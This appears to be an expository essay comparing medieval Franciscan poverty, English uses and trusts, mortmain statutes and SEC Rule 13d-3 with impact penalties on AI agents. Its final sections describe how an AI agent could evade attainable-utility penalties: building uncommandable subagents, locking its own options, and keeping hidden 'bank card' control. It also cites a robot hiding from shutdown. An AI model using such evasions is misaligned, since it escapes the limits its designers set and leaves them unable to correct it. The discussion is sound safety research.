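One test of whether the friars' poverty was real is whether they could enforce a claim to the goods they used. If a papal official padlocked their library and they could get a judge to open it, they would have something very like a property right, whatever they called it. By law they could not, and Clement V had told them to stay out of lawsuits over goods, so the arrangement passes the test in law. It may have failed in practice, since John says the friars were still pursuing goods in court. Other people could also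 protect the friars, as when Nicholas asked bishops to make heirs pay over legacies.

One test of the friars' poverty is whether the owner of their goods ever acted like one, by taking a share of the benefit, refusing a sale or asking for something back. John's evidence on this is strong because he was the owner, and he says the Church received nothing while the friars sold and exchanged its goods. The arrangement clearly fails this test, though the popes were as much at fault as the friars. Earlier popes had required permission for sales, and John could have made his title real by enforcing that requirement or by taking back a few books that a friary didn't need, but he chose to give up the title.

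Someone who truly lives as a guest should behave differently from an owner. Kilcullen retells a story about Francis and his companions living in an old shed. A peasant wanted to use it and expected them to resist, so he drove his donkey inside. They moved out and left him the shed. John complained that the friars of his own time behaved like ordinary owners.

John's evidence for this is weaker than it looks. He compares the friars before and after *Exiit*, but under Gregory's and Innocent's rulings they had not been owners before it, so the comparison can show at most that *Exiit* itself made little difference. His other comparison is better, because orders such as the Dominicans begged and preached as the Franciscans did but owned things in common. If the Franciscans were as anxious about goods as these orders were, going without title had not helped. But John gives no examples, and he was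 not impartial.

Michael denied the premise because he thought giving up ownership does remove the anxiety that ownership brings. John answered with the example of a slave whose master lets him manage some property, which the slave doesn't own but still has to worry about. In general, John thought, the person who benefits from a thing worries about it more than someone with a bare title does, and the friars did worry about their goods more than the Church did. This seems right, since the friars had kept the benefit of the goods and people tend to worry about what they benefit from. A family that rents its home, for example, will notice a leaking roof before the landlord does.

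A friar could reduce that anxiety by needing less, as the strict party had wanted when it argued that the vow required poor use. Kilcullen observes that Michael's group said little about this. Its members defended the legal side of poverty skillfully but mostly left the practical side unaddressed. John had already persecuted the friars who were most eager to live on less, so he had little standing to criticize the others for not doing so.

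### What the pope could withdraw

John's decree is evidence of how much the friars depended on their owner. Bonagratia of Bergamo, who represented the order at the papal court, made an official protest. John issued a revised version in January 1323, but he still refused to own most of what people gave the friars, and they could not make him continue. The order had built its way of life around owning nothing, and John could end this against its will by giving up ownership, even if all the goods stayed where they were.

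This was a drawback of making the pope the owner. The friars relied less on individual donors, each of whom could take back only the house he held for them, but their whole position depended on each later pope agreeing with Nicholas.

The episode is weaker evidence that the friars depended on the pope for housing. John gave up his ownership but didn't withdraw his permission, so the friars were left holding more than they wanted. An eviction would have been better evidence. According to the defenders, a pope could have evicted the friars at any time, and this power is part of what distinguishes a friar from an owner who merely calls himself a guest. But John said that the Church had never profited from its title, which suggests that no pope had used this power to enrich the Church.

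The friars said that they held everything at the pope's pleasure, yet they objected when John changed the arrangement. In *Quia quorundam*, John reports how they reconciled the two. They accepted that a pope may reverse his predecessor's orders, but not his predecessor's definitions on faith and morals. They could therefore have given up a house if John had asked for it, but they would not accept his claim that their poverty had never been possible, because they believed that earlier popes had settled that question for good.

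## Trusts, and laws that count another's holdings as one's own

The friars relied on towns as well as popes to own property for them. English towns began to hold houses for the friars in the 1220s, about twenty years before Innocent IV's declaration. They did so through a *use*, an arrangement in which someone conveys land to one person to hold for the benefit of another. The modern trust, in which a trustee holds property for a beneficiary, developed from the use.

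At first, a use worked only if the person who held the land honored it. The legal historian Frederic Maitland (1894), in *The Origin of Uses*, cites a case from 1224 in which a man leaving for the Holy Land entrusted his land to his brother, to keep to the use of the man's sons. After the man died, his eldest son asked for the land, but the brother refused. They went to court and settled, and each took half.

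### Towns as owners

Nine friars landed at Dover in September 1224. *Theories of origin as to the progenitor of the trust* (Zartaloudis, 2012) draws on the order's early chronicler, Thomas of Eccleston, to describe how townspeople held property for the friars. In Canterbury, the townspeople offered them a chapel and a house. The friars did not want to own anything, so the property went to the community of the city, which lent it to them for as long as the citizens pleased. In Oxford, Richard the Miller gave the townspeople a plot to hold for the friars' use.

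Maitland found the same arrangement in London, where by the middle of the century donors had conveyed many plots to the city for the friars' benefit. He concluded that the friars were apparently the first in England to employ the use on a large scale. He did not think they had invented it, because the Latin phrase *ad opus* ("on behalf of") appears in much older English documents. In a charter of 809, for example, a king gives land to a churchman on behalf of a church and its monks.

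A town made a good owner because it would not die and leave the house to an unfriendly heir. The friars had no claim against the citizens, but they had powerful protectors. Maitland remarks that if Londoners had misappropriated the friars' houses, the Church would soon have placed them under an interdict (a ban on church services).

In 1308 the Oxford friars used their lack of title as a defence in court. A widow named Alice sued the head of the friary for a third of two houses and three cottages, the share she could claim of land her husband had owned during their marriage. Her husband had sold the property to the Earl of Cornwall, who granted the friars "the full use" of it. The head of the friary replied that he owned none of it and claimed nothing except at the will of the king, who was the earl's heir. If he was right, Alice had sued the wrong party. The legal historian Stephen DeVine,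 whom Zartaloudis follows on this point, thinks she should have petitioned the king. The case report does not record a judgment.

The earl's deed doesn't quite fit the friars' plea, because it let them dispose of the buildings freely after his death, "by removing them or otherwise", which an owner can normally do and a guest cannot. Zartaloudis suggests that the words may only stress how freely the friars were to use the buildings. But John XXII later objected to the pope's title on similar grounds.

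### Whether the friars shaped the trust

Avini's *The Origins of the Modern English Trust Revisited* sets out several rival theories of where the English use came from. One traces it to the Roman *fideicommissum*, by which a man left property to someone who could legally inherit, trusting him to pass it on to someone who could not. Maitland objected that the *fideicommissum* was created by will, while early English uses hardly ever were. He looked instead to Frankish law, which let a landowner give a third person possession of his land to pass on to a chosen heir.

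Another theory is that the use came from the *waqf* of Islamic law. An owner permanently dedicates the income from a property to a particular purpose, such as the upkeep of a mosque or the support of his family, and an administrator then manages the property for the beneficiaries. The three roles match those of a use quite well. According to Zartaloudis, Avini combines this theory with Maitland's evidence about the friars, who were active in the Middle East and might have brought the idea home. Francis himself travelled there in 1219 and 1220.

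Nobody has shown that the friars borrowed the idea, though they certainly had the opportunity. Zartaloudis points out that a beneficiary of a *waqf* has a legal interest in the income, which a friar could not accept, so the friars would have had to remove that feature. They may not have needed a foreign model, because property owners around Assisi were already letting friars live on their premises without giving them any rights during Francis's lifetime.

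The word "use" looks like evidence of the friars' influence because their own term was *usus*, but Maitland argued that the English word comes from *opus* by way of the Old French *oes*. Zartaloudis thinks later historians have made too much of this difference, because medieval scribes treated the two Latin words as interchangeable and often wrote both. He thinks the English use had no single origin. He adds that the chancellors who later developed the law of uses were mostly churchmen with some training in canon law, and would have known the papal rulings on the friars.

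The evidence is fairly good that the friars were early and prominent beneficiaries of uses. The claim that they changed the law is much more speculative, because the later cases on uses concern other people.

### When courts began to protect the beneficiary

Most people who created uses were landowners with worldly motives. The common law, which the king's ordinary courts applied, did not let landowners leave land by will, and it gave their lords valuable rights when a landowner died. If a knight's heir was under 21, for instance, the lord could take over the land and keep its profits, minus the cost of maintaining the heir, until the heir came of age.

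In *The Unincorporate Body*, Maitland describes how landowners usually got around the dues owed to a lord at a landholder's death and the bar on leaving land by will. A landowner conveyed his land to several friends, who held it for his benefit while he went on living there. When one friend died, the others could bring in a replacement, so the land always had a living owner and the lord never got his dues. The landowner also told his friends who should have the land after his death, which gave him something close to a will.

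But the common law treated the friends as the owners, and the beneficiary could not sue them. A landowner could attach a condition when he conveyed the land, and he or his heir could take the land back if the friends broke it. This was little help to a younger daughter after his death, because only the heir could then enforce the condition, and he would have had the land himself if her father had not created the use.

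Other courts gradually began to enforce uses. The historian Richard Helmholz, whose work Zartaloudis summarizes, found that church courts at Canterbury and Rochester did so between 1375 and 1450, in cases where the original landowner had died. By the 1390s the chancellor, who headed the court of Chancery, could also order the holders to convey land as the landowner's will directed. Chancery offered remedies where the ordinary courts gave none. Maitland (1904), in *Trust and Corporation*, suggests that Chancery saved uses but was equally saved by them, because they gave it work that hardly anyone objected to.

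A beneficiary also needed protection if the holder sold the land to a stranger. Chancery came to treat a buyer as knowing whatever a prudent buyer would have learned from the title deeds, so a buyer who hadn't read them still had to honour a trust they would have revealed. Maitland calls this rule the keystone of the law of trusts.

In the earlier example, the agent lost 3 points on average through its dependent's failures. If a court could raise the dependent's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.95, that average loss would fall to half a point. Enforcement therefore makes it more attractive to let someone else hold things.

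It also makes the beneficiary look more like an owner. Maitland says that a beneficiary's right may in the end be only a claim against the trustee, but that the English habitually think of it as a kind of ownership. From 1484 a beneficiary could even sell the land and give the buyer good title, although someone else legally owned it.

This protection was a problem for friars, because a friar whom Chancery protected as a beneficiary could enforce a claim to the house he lived in, and his poverty would look like a sham. Zartaloudis therefore holds that an enforceable use would have conflicted with the friars' vow. Even if a friar promised never to sue, he would still have a right of using, which his order had renounced.

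### The mortmain statutes

English lords objected to religious landowners because lords collected dues when a tenant died or left an heir under age. A monastery did neither, so a lord whose tenant gave land to one lost those dues for good. Lawyers called land ownership by religious bodies *mortmain*, or "dead hand". *The Statute of 1279 and Its Antecedents* (2012) describes decades of complaints from landlords before Edward I acted.

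An earlier ban had covered only religious houses, and their lawyers had found ways round it, including leases for a thousand years. According to *The Mortmain Licensing System, 1280-1307* (2023), the new statute prohibited any permanent grant of land, rents or similar property to religious houses, bishops, parish priests or other holders of church office. The penalty was forfeiture. The statute also forbade people to acquire land in mortmain by any trick or device.

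People could still get a licence from the king. *The Franciscan friars of Maidstone* (British History Online, 1926) records that John atte Water obtained one in 1331 to give the Franciscans two houses and six acres at Maidstone, though the friary was never founded. The licence named the friars themselves as the recipients, nine years after John XXII had refused to own most of what they used.

The statute of 1279 still allowed the arrangement the friars had used since Canterbury. A town was not a religious body, so it could take the title to a house while the friars lived there. In 1391 Parliament extended the ban to towns, and to land anyone held to the use of religious people. This rule of attribution counted land as a religious body's if that body had the benefit, whoever had the title.

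The statute of 1391 doesn't seem to have covered an owner who let friars live in his house. DeVine gives the example of Richard Gobion, a knight at Northampton. Such an owner conveyed nothing, so there was no grant for the statute to forbid. This gap did not defeat the law's purpose, because Gobion would eventually die and his lord would collect the usual dues. But if a town held the house for the friars, the lord would never collect those dues, because a town, like a monastery, does not die.

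### The Statute of Uses

Parliament had left ordinary landowners' uses alone, and by 1502 most English land was in uses. The king, as the greatest feudal lord, lost the most revenue as a result. Encyclopedia.com's *Statute of Uses* reports that Henry VIII pressed for restrictions because of this loss. Parliament passed the Statute of Uses in 1536 (1535 by the calendar of the time).

The statute covered land that one person held to the "Use, Confidence, or Trust" of another, and it made the beneficiary the legal owner (*Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland*, 1912, Maryland State Archives). If a landowner conveyed his fields to three friends to hold for his own use, the title immediately returned to him, and his lord could collect dues when he died. A later Irish version, the *Statute of Uses 1634* (Irish Statute Book), lists "secret fraudulent conveyances" among the problems it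 was meant to solve.

Most rules of attribution count a thing as someone's for a particular purpose without changing who holds the title, but the Statute of Uses transferred the title itself to the beneficiary. Applied to a friar, it would have made him an owner against his will, much as John XXII's decree had done to the whole order. Henry VIII closed the English friaries within a few years, so the question hardly arose.

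The statute still allowed some trusts. It applied only to land, so people could still hold money and goods for one another. Courts also decided that it did not apply when the holder had real work to do, such as collecting rents and paying them to the beneficiary.

Lawyers later found another way around the statute, the "use upon a use". A landowner would convey land to Adam, to the use of Beth, to the use of Carol. Under the statute, the title passed from Adam to Beth, but not from Beth to Carol. Once Chancery was willing to make Beth hold the land for Carol, the parties could create a trust again by adding one more name to the deed.

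### Rule 13d-3

Modern attribution rules usually cover indirect arrangements of any length. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, wrote Rule 13d-3 to deal with hidden shareholdings. Anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it, so that other investors can see when someone may be gaining control. An investor could avoid this by leaving shares in other people's names, so the rule defines who counts as a beneficial owner. eCFR's *Determination of beneficial owner* gives the text in force on 17 July 2026.

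Under the rule, a person is a beneficial owner of a share if she has or shares either of two powers:

- **Voting power** is the power to vote the share or to direct how someone else votes it.
- **Investment power** is the power to sell the share or to direct its sale.

She can have the power directly or indirectly, through a contract, an understanding, a relationship or anything else.

Suppose a company has 100 million shares. Ann owns 3 million, and she can tell the trustee of a family trust how to vote another 1.5 million. She also has an option to buy 1 million new shares from the company next month. The rule counts shares that a person has a right to acquire within sixty days, so Ann's total is 5.5 million. For her percentage, it also adds the million new shares to the company's total:

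5.5 ÷ 101 ≈ 5.4%.

Ann has to report. If she could not exercise the option for another six months, she would have only 4.5% and would not need to. But if she had bought the option to influence control of the company, it would count immediately.

The rule can count the same shares as belonging to several people. If the trustee can sell the 1.5 million shares, they count as the trustee's as well as Ann's. This would be harsh if the law took away any shares above 5%, but it only requires disclosure.

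A separate clause covers anyone who uses a trust, a proxy or any other device to shed beneficial ownership as part of a plan to evade the reporting requirements. Suppose Ann gives her cousin the sole power to vote and sell a million of her shares for a year, purely to stay below 5%. The shares still count as hers, even though she has neither power during that year. Appointing a dependent therefore counts when the motive is evasion. The clause's weakness is that somebody has to prove the plan. The SEC will find that difficult if Ann can show that she was about to spend the year at sea.

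### Control or benefit

In trust law, a beneficial owner is the person for whose benefit a trustee holds property. Rule 13d-3 instead defines the term by control. Under the rule, a trustee who makes all the decisions for a child's trust is a beneficial owner, even if he gets nothing from it. The child is not one unless the trust is about to end, even if every dividend goes towards her education.

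Trusts routinely separate control from benefit, so lawmakers writing any rule that attributes trust property have to decide which of the two matters more for their purpose. If the rule counted only people who had both, neither the trustee nor the child would count, and anyone could escape it by setting up a trust. If either were enough, everyone whose pension fund owned some of a company's shares would count as a beneficial owner of that company.

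Control is the natural test for a law about who might take over a company. A test of benefit suited the statute of 1391 better, because a lord lost his dues whether or not the monks gave the holder any orders. For a vow of poverty, control would suit a vow meant to free people from managing property, and benefit one meant to make them live as the poor do.

American securities law uses both tests, for different questions. Large shareholders sometimes have to hand over their profits from quick trades in a company's shares. An appeals court opinion on FindLaw explains that a 1991 rule uses the test in Rule 13d-3 only to decide who holds more than 10%. Whose profits count depends on who has a financial interest in the shares.

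The SEC's control test is hard to apply to cash-settled swaps. Suppose a bank agrees to pay Ann whatever she would have gained by owning a million shares, and she agrees to pay the bank if the price falls. The swap gives Ann no vote. But the bank will often buy a million shares to protect itself, and it may want to vote them in a way that pleases a good client, or sell them to her when the swap ends.

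In *CSX Corp. v. Children's Investment Fund Management (UK) LLP* (2011), one judge took the view that such a swap alone does not make the investor a beneficial owner of the bank's shares. In his view, she does become one if she and the bank have an understanding that the bank will buy the shares as a hedge, sell them to her when the swap ends, or vote them in a certain way.

In 2022 the SEC proposed to count holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners of the underlying shares. The current text of the rule contains no such provision, and the SEC (2023) instead issued guidance on when such a holder may already count as a beneficial owner under the rule.

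| Arrangement | Who gains if the shares rise | Do the shares count as Ann's? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann directs how a trustee votes shares for her nephew | The nephew | Yes |
| A trustee makes all decisions about shares for Ann | Ann | No, unless the trust is about to end or she can revoke it soon |
| Ann has a cash-settled swap and no understanding about the bank's shares | Ann | Probably not |
| An admirer buys shares and votes as Ann would like, unasked | The admirer | No |

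### Holders who are merely sympathetic

The admirer in the last row, Ben, is a dependent because his shares serve Ann's plans. Suppose he owns 4% of the company, reads Ann's newspaper interviews and always votes for what she supports, but has never met her. A test of control doesn't cover him because she can't tell him what to do, and a test of financial benefit doesn't cover him because he keeps his own dividends. The clause on schemes doesn't apply either, because Ann has set nothing up. American law also has a rule for shareholders who act together as a group. The SEC's 2023 guidance covers how it applies to ordinary contacts between shareholders, but Ann and Ben have had none.

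A law that also counted the shares of sympathetic holders would be unfair to Ann. She could go over a limit without doing anything or even knowing about it, and she could not get back under it, because she cannot make Ben sell. A rival could put her in breach by buying shares and pretending to admire her.

Yet sympathy and control are sometimes hard to tell apart, as with the steward who buys whatever a Buddhist monk mentions. If Ben votes his shares however Ann says she would like, she may have a good deal of power over them. She is in effect directing his vote if he would change it when she changed her mind, but if he would go on voting as before, they merely happen to agree. Unless Ann changes her mind, the voting record will look the same in both cases.

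## Penalties on an AI agent's own power, and the subagent that escapes them

Designers who have a model of the world an AI agent acts in can sometimes calculate how well the agent could achieve a different goal if it switched to that goal now. They can then lower the agent's reward when its actions change that ability. This is one kind of impact penalty, a term that reduces an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world or its own power. Researchers proposed the best-known versions between 2017 and 2020.

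### Why researchers wanted AI to have little impact

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) start from everyday instructions, such as making paperclips, filtering spam from an account or curing one person's cancer, which all become dangerous if the AI is powerful enough. They suggest giving the AI a general aim of changing the world very little, instead of specifying everything it must leave alone. Many otherwise unsafe goals would then be safe. The designers would have to define "very little" and make sure that the AI still did something useful.

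Naiff and Goel (2023) review this work in *Low-impact agency* and explain why limiting a machine's impact looked easier than teaching it human values. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it changes a great deal. Designers can also tolerate errors in one direction, since a machine that overestimates its impact merely does less than it could.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of irreversible acts. A robot crossing a room would break a vase if it took the shortest route, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on such acts would rule out the omelette, but a penalty can be large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking the vase and still be smaller than the reward for the omelette.

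### Attainable utility preservation

An agent's attainable utility is how well it could achieve some given goal from where it stands, if it tried. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed penalising an agent for changing it. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designers give the agent a main reward *R* and a list of auxiliary goals that it is not supposed to pursue. Its score for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

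*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) ÷ Scale(*s*),

where

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|.

*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the best total the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one turn. The scale is the sum of all the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), so the result does not depend on the units used to score the goals. The weight is λ.

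Suppose a workshop robot has three auxiliary goals, on which it could score 5, 4 and 1 if it did nothing this turn. The sum of these scores, 10, is the scale for the penalty. Spilling a can of paint would lower the scores to 2, 3 and 1, a total change of 4, so the penalty is 4/10, or 0.4. Picking up a master key would raise the scores to 7, 6 and 3, a total change of 6, so the penalty is 0.6. The robot is penalized more for taking the key than for spilling the paint, even though the key makes every goal easier to achieve.

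Penalising an agent for becoming more capable can discourage it from evading shutdown. Turner and his co-authors give the example of a factory robot that expects its operators to switch it off. The robot can achieve more by hiding than it could when switched off, so a penalty that covered only losses would not apply to hiding. If the robot hid, its designers would find it hard to correct a mistake in its main goal.

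They tested the method in five small simulated grids. In each, the robot could do something undesirable while earning its reward, such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. The method normally used thirty random auxiliary goals, which had nothing to do with crates or people. It still worked well, and as few as five goals were enough, probably because an act that makes one goal harder often makes many others harder too.

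The simplest version of the penalty failed to stop the robot from disabling its off-switch, because it covered only the next turn and the shutdown came later. Setting the penalty's weight, λ, too high made the robot useless. Reaching the target ended the run, after which the robot could achieve nothing, so the penalty equalled the whole scale, which came to λ after weighting. The robot's score for finishing was therefore 1 − λ. With λ above 1, that score was negative and the robot never finished.

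The robots in these tests could move in four directions or stay put. They could not build anything, so the tests couldn't have revealed a problem with subagents.

### What to compare the world with

An impact penalty needs a *baseline*, an imagined state of the world to compare with the actual one. Krakovna and colleagues show how the obvious choices of baseline go wrong.

One baseline for the penalty is the world as it was when the agent started. In one example, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the world can't return to its starting state, and the agent is penalised even though it didn't cause the change. The agent therefore has a reason to take the dish off the belt before it reaches him.

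Another baseline is the world in which the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But suppose the designers reward the agent for saving a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase breaks in the imagined world, so an intact vase counts against the agent on every turn. The agent can avoid further penalties by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. An agent told to cure a patient's cancer could have a similar reason to undo its work, since the patient dies in the world where it never acted.

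Turner and colleagues use a *stepwise* baseline, which compares acting with doing nothing for one turn from the agent's current state. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase and has no reason to break it afterwards. However, a one-turn comparison misses delayed effects, such as a vase being smashed five turns after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. Researchers therefore added *inaction rollouts*, which calculate what would happen over the following turns if the agent did nothing more.

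Rollouts also have a drawback. Naiff and Goel describe a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. The baseline for judging the effect of steering is then a crash, which is a strange standard.

### The red button

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2020 with *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which is the source of the opening example of a robot that builds a second robot. The robot's main reward is one point when any robot reaches the blue button. Its single auxiliary goal is to have a robot press the red one. Each turn of delay discounts a point by a factor of γ. If the robot is *d* steps from the red button, its power over the button is γ^*d*, the discounted value of walking straight there.

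Suppose γ is 0.9, so that a point loses a tenth of its value each turn. The robot starts 8 steps from the red button, where its power is 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes one step from the red one. There the robot's power is 0.90, and it loses 0.47 times the weight of the penalty on that turn alone.

Armstrong begins with a penalty that covers only gains in power and compares the robot's position with the one it would have if it had never moved. If the penalty's weight is high enough, the robot takes a winding corridor that keeps it at least 8 steps from the red button. The journey takes 28 turns, by which time the point is worth only 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05.

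A subagent can take the short route in 9 turns. If it were ready at once, the point would be worth 0.39. The robot does better by building the subagent than by walking if construction takes fewer than 19 turns. When the subagent stands beside the red button, it could press the button on its next move, but the robot is still 8 steps away. The formula includes only the robot's power, which remains 0.43, so the penalty is zero.

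### Giving up command

The arrangement fails if the subagent takes orders. Suppose the maker could shout "Go south!" when the subagent is beside the red button, and the subagent would obey. The maker could then have the button pressed in one turn without moving, so the maker's power would be 0.90 and it would lose the same 0.47 as if it stood there itself. This holds even if the maker never intends to shout, because the penalty depends on what the maker could achieve if it tried.

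To avoid this, an obedient subagent would have to keep 8 steps away from the red button and take the long corridor, which would make it no better than its maker. In Armstrong's view, an agent with total control over a subagent is acting through it, and the penalty correctly reflects this. The maker can escape the penalty only by giving up some of that control.

The maker has to give up quite a lot of control over the subagent to avoid a penalty. Suppose the subagent obeyed one order in ten, at random. The maker could spend a turn shouting an order, then walk to the button itself if nothing happened. This plan is worth 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.39 = 0.44, slightly more than the 0.43 the maker had before, so even a subagent this unreliable would bring a small penalty.

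An attainable utility penalty is therefore much stricter than the Buddhist rules on stewards, which let a monk hint but not give orders. If the subagent would respond to a hint, the penalty treats the hint the same as a command. Only a subagent that acts without being told escapes the penalty, as one would expect of a limit on power in Tarsney's sense.

A robot can give up command much more easily than a monk or a friar can, because it doesn't have to rely on a steward's memory or a pope's goodwill. It writes its subagent's program, so it can give the subagent goals that match its own and won't change. The robot needs control only until the subagent starts moving. Armstrong notes that this timing matters, because a nearly finished subagent that the robot could still reprogram might count as extra power.

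The robot can't correct mistakes after the subagent sets off, so it couldn't redirect the subagent if somebody moved the blue button. But the subagent doesn't have to be very reliable to be worth building. If construction takes 5 turns, the subagent reaches the blue button on turn 14, when the point is worth 0.23. A subagent that succeeds a quarter of the time is worth 0.057 on average, a little more than the 0.052 for walking.

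The people who set the penalty may suffer more from this loss of command than the robot does. They wanted an agent with little power, but the penalty gives that agent a reason to build a more powerful one that obeys nobody, including its maker. If the designers notice the subagent and order the robot to send it somewhere else, the robot can't comply.

The robot might be able to keep a veto over the subagent, though. Telling the subagent to stop would not help anyone reach the red button, so in this grid the penalty does not count the veto as power. But in a world with many auxiliary goals, stopping a capable subagent would probably help with some of them, and the penalty would then count the veto too.

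### What still binds the subagent

The penalty still constrains the subagent in this version of the grid. Suppose the red button lies in the middle of the short corridor, so that any robot taking the corridor to the blue button has to step on the red one. Once the subagent sets off down the corridor, the maker could have the red button pressed just by waiting. The maker's power and the penalty both rise as the subagent approaches the red button, so the subagent has to go the long way round.

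Armstrong says the general effect is to change the restriction from "do not have the power to do this" to "do not do this". The original agent must stay out of easy reach of the button, but the subagent can get as close as it likes as long as it doesn't press the button.

The difference is clearer if the red button gives its point only when a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then cross the button without its maker incurring a penalty, by pausing there for one extra turn to make the number even. The maker can't do the same, because its power is measured as if it would try to get the point, and so wouldn't pause.

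A rule against causing particular harms is still useful. Designers could choose auxiliary goals that correspond to those harms, and the subagent would have to avoid causing them. But the designers chose to penalize power because they couldn't list every harm in advance, and the penalty doesn't limit the subagent's power.

With the stepwise baseline, even the rule against pressing the button can disappear. The maker builds the subagent and does nothing from then on. Since the baseline is also to do nothing, the maker's actions match it and the penalty stays at zero, whatever the subagent does. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, another of Armstrong's posts, finds that this defeats every kind of impact penalty, at least in a world without chance events. Only building the subagent could bring a penalty, and the maker can avoid that by programming the subagent to leave the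 maker's prospects unchanged until construction is finished.

### Whether rollouts charge for the subagent

A commenter on that post objected that nobody should use the stepwise baseline without inaction rollouts, because without them it misses all delayed effects, whether or not subagents are involved. With rollouts, the formula compares the future in which the agent builds the subagent and then does nothing with the future in which the agent does nothing from the start. If the subagent changes something that an auxiliary goal covers, the two futures differ and the agent receives a penalty.

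On this view, the grid example works only because of how Armstrong set it up. The commenter was discussing an auxiliary goal that rewards only the maker for pressing the red button, and a subagent that never goes to the button. Designers could choose goals that any subagent would be bound to affect, such as the world being in any state other than the one it was in before the subagent existed. If the agent did nothing, the world would stay in that state, but an active subagent would soon change it.

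Armstrong replied that rollouts in effect turn the stepwise baseline into one in which the agent does nothing from the moment it creates the subagent. This again bars the subagent from pressing the red button, but still lets it acquire the power to press it. In an earlier version of the example, this power was the ability to teleport, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

He also argued that some penalty for building a subagent isn't enough. Designers want the agent to do something useful, so they set the penalty's weight low enough that acting is worthwhile. An intelligent subagent can control its effects on the auxiliary goals very finely, so building one may incur a smaller penalty than any of the safe actions the designers had in mind.

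The commenter agreed that this comparison matters and added a reason why it might favor the subagent. Under rollouts, an agent steering along a winding road is penalized for every turn of the wheel, because letting go would lead to a crash each time. Once it has built a subagent, it can stop acting, and it isn't penalized in this way for the subagent's steering. The commenter considered this a general flaw in rollouts that needed fixing.

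The objection shows that designers can heavily penalize building a subagent. But they would have to choose the auxiliary goals with subagents in mind, and then check that building one is penalized more than doing the job directly. This removes much of the method's appeal, which was that it worked with random goals.

### Low cash and a bank card

So far the penalty has covered only gains in power. A penalty on losses gives the robot the opposite incentive, which is to keep command of its subagent. Suppose the robot starts 15 steps from the red button and has the only pair of legs. If it gives them to a subagent that ignores orders, it can no longer get to the button, and its power falls from 0.21 to zero. An obedient subagent avoids this loss, because the robot can always send it to the button.

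Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become stronger than such penalties allow, but not weaker. An agent that must not gain power benefits from a subagent it can't command, while an agent that must not lose power benefits from being able to command its subagent.

Attainable utility preservation penalises both increases and decreases, so the maker needs something in between. Armstrong compares this to carrying very little cash while keeping the ability to get more. If the auxiliary goal were to have cash, he could spend or drop whatever he was carrying but keep a bank card, so that he could always withdraw more.

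In the grid, the robot starts 8 steps from the red button and gives its legs to the subagent. The subagent must stay close enough to reach the button 8 turns after an order, but it must never get there sooner. The robot's power therefore stays exactly what it was at the start, although the subagent may be able to do much more on its own.

In Armstrong's most extreme example, the maker sits silently in a box inside its subagent, which has promised to obey it in certain circumstances that will never arise. The promises keep the maker's measured power at the right level while the subagent pursues their shared goal under a weaker penalty. The maker has even less real control than the pope had as legal owner of the friars' houses, because the pope could have evicted the friars.

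With many auxiliary goals, the subagent would have to satisfy many such conditions at once. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could manage this, since he found ways to do it himself in the simple cases and a real agent would have far more actions to choose from. The agent would also only need to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. His conclusion is plausible, but he reached it by reasoning about small grids and doesn't report any trained agent that discovered the trick.

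### An agent that ties its own hands

The robot can also avoid the penalty without a subagent. Suppose it can lock its own wheels so that it can't turn while moving. If it goes straight down the short corridor with its wheels locked, it passes the red button without being able to turn towards it. Its power over the red button doesn't rise, so it reaches the blue button quickly and incurs no penalty.

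Armstrong's general point is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, and the agent can evade it by restricting its own future actions. One way is to give up command of a subagent. The agent then loses the option of sending the subagent to the red button, just as the robot that locks its wheels loses the option of turning.

Although a robot that really can't turn towards the red button is safer than one that can, this can still be a loophole because the robot chooses which options to give up. It can remove the few that its auxiliary goals measure and keep the rest, so its score for power stays low while its real power grows. If the auxiliary goals covered everything that mattered, the robot would have nothing useful left to keep. But they are only a sample, which works less well when the agent knows which goals are in it.

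### The boulder

The natural fix is to add the subagent's power to the maker's, but designers would first have to define what counts as a subagent.

Armstrong thinks this is very hard. In his example, the robot could get the blue button pressed by rolling a boulder down the corridor past the red one. It makes no sense to ask how easily the boulder could press the red button if it decided to, since its momentum carries it straight on. But a subagent with a fixed program will also go straight on, because the laws of physics determine its path through its code just as they determine the boulder's through its momentum. A definition that covers the subagent but not the boulder has to treat the two differently, and it isn't clear on what grounds.

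A definition based on intelligence would exclude the boulder, but a simple machine that only drives forward would remain a hard case. The definition might also have to cover people because, as Naiff and Goel point out, an agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building anything. If the designers then counted the powers of everyone who might help the agent, it could exceed its limit because of someone it had never met, as Ann could if the law counted Ben's shares as hers.

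A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post thought that the formula fails because it doesn't distinguish humans from subagents. Removing the comparison with doing nothing would make the agent want to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. The commenter compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on his age and much else. People have developed complicated rules about accountability for such cases, and robust impact measures might need similar rules, written for the particular world the agent acts in.

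Turner disagreed, replying that "responsibility" is a red herring in impact measurement and that there was already evidence of simple measures working in complex environments. He has a point about blame, since a designer who wants to prevent a disaster doesn't need to know whether the robot or its subagent would be at fault. But a formula for the agent's own power still has to define which powers count as the agent's own, and the subagent escapes the penalty because that definition is too narrow. Evidence from complex environments would help only if the agents in them could build or recruit others.

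### Measures that do not mention the agent

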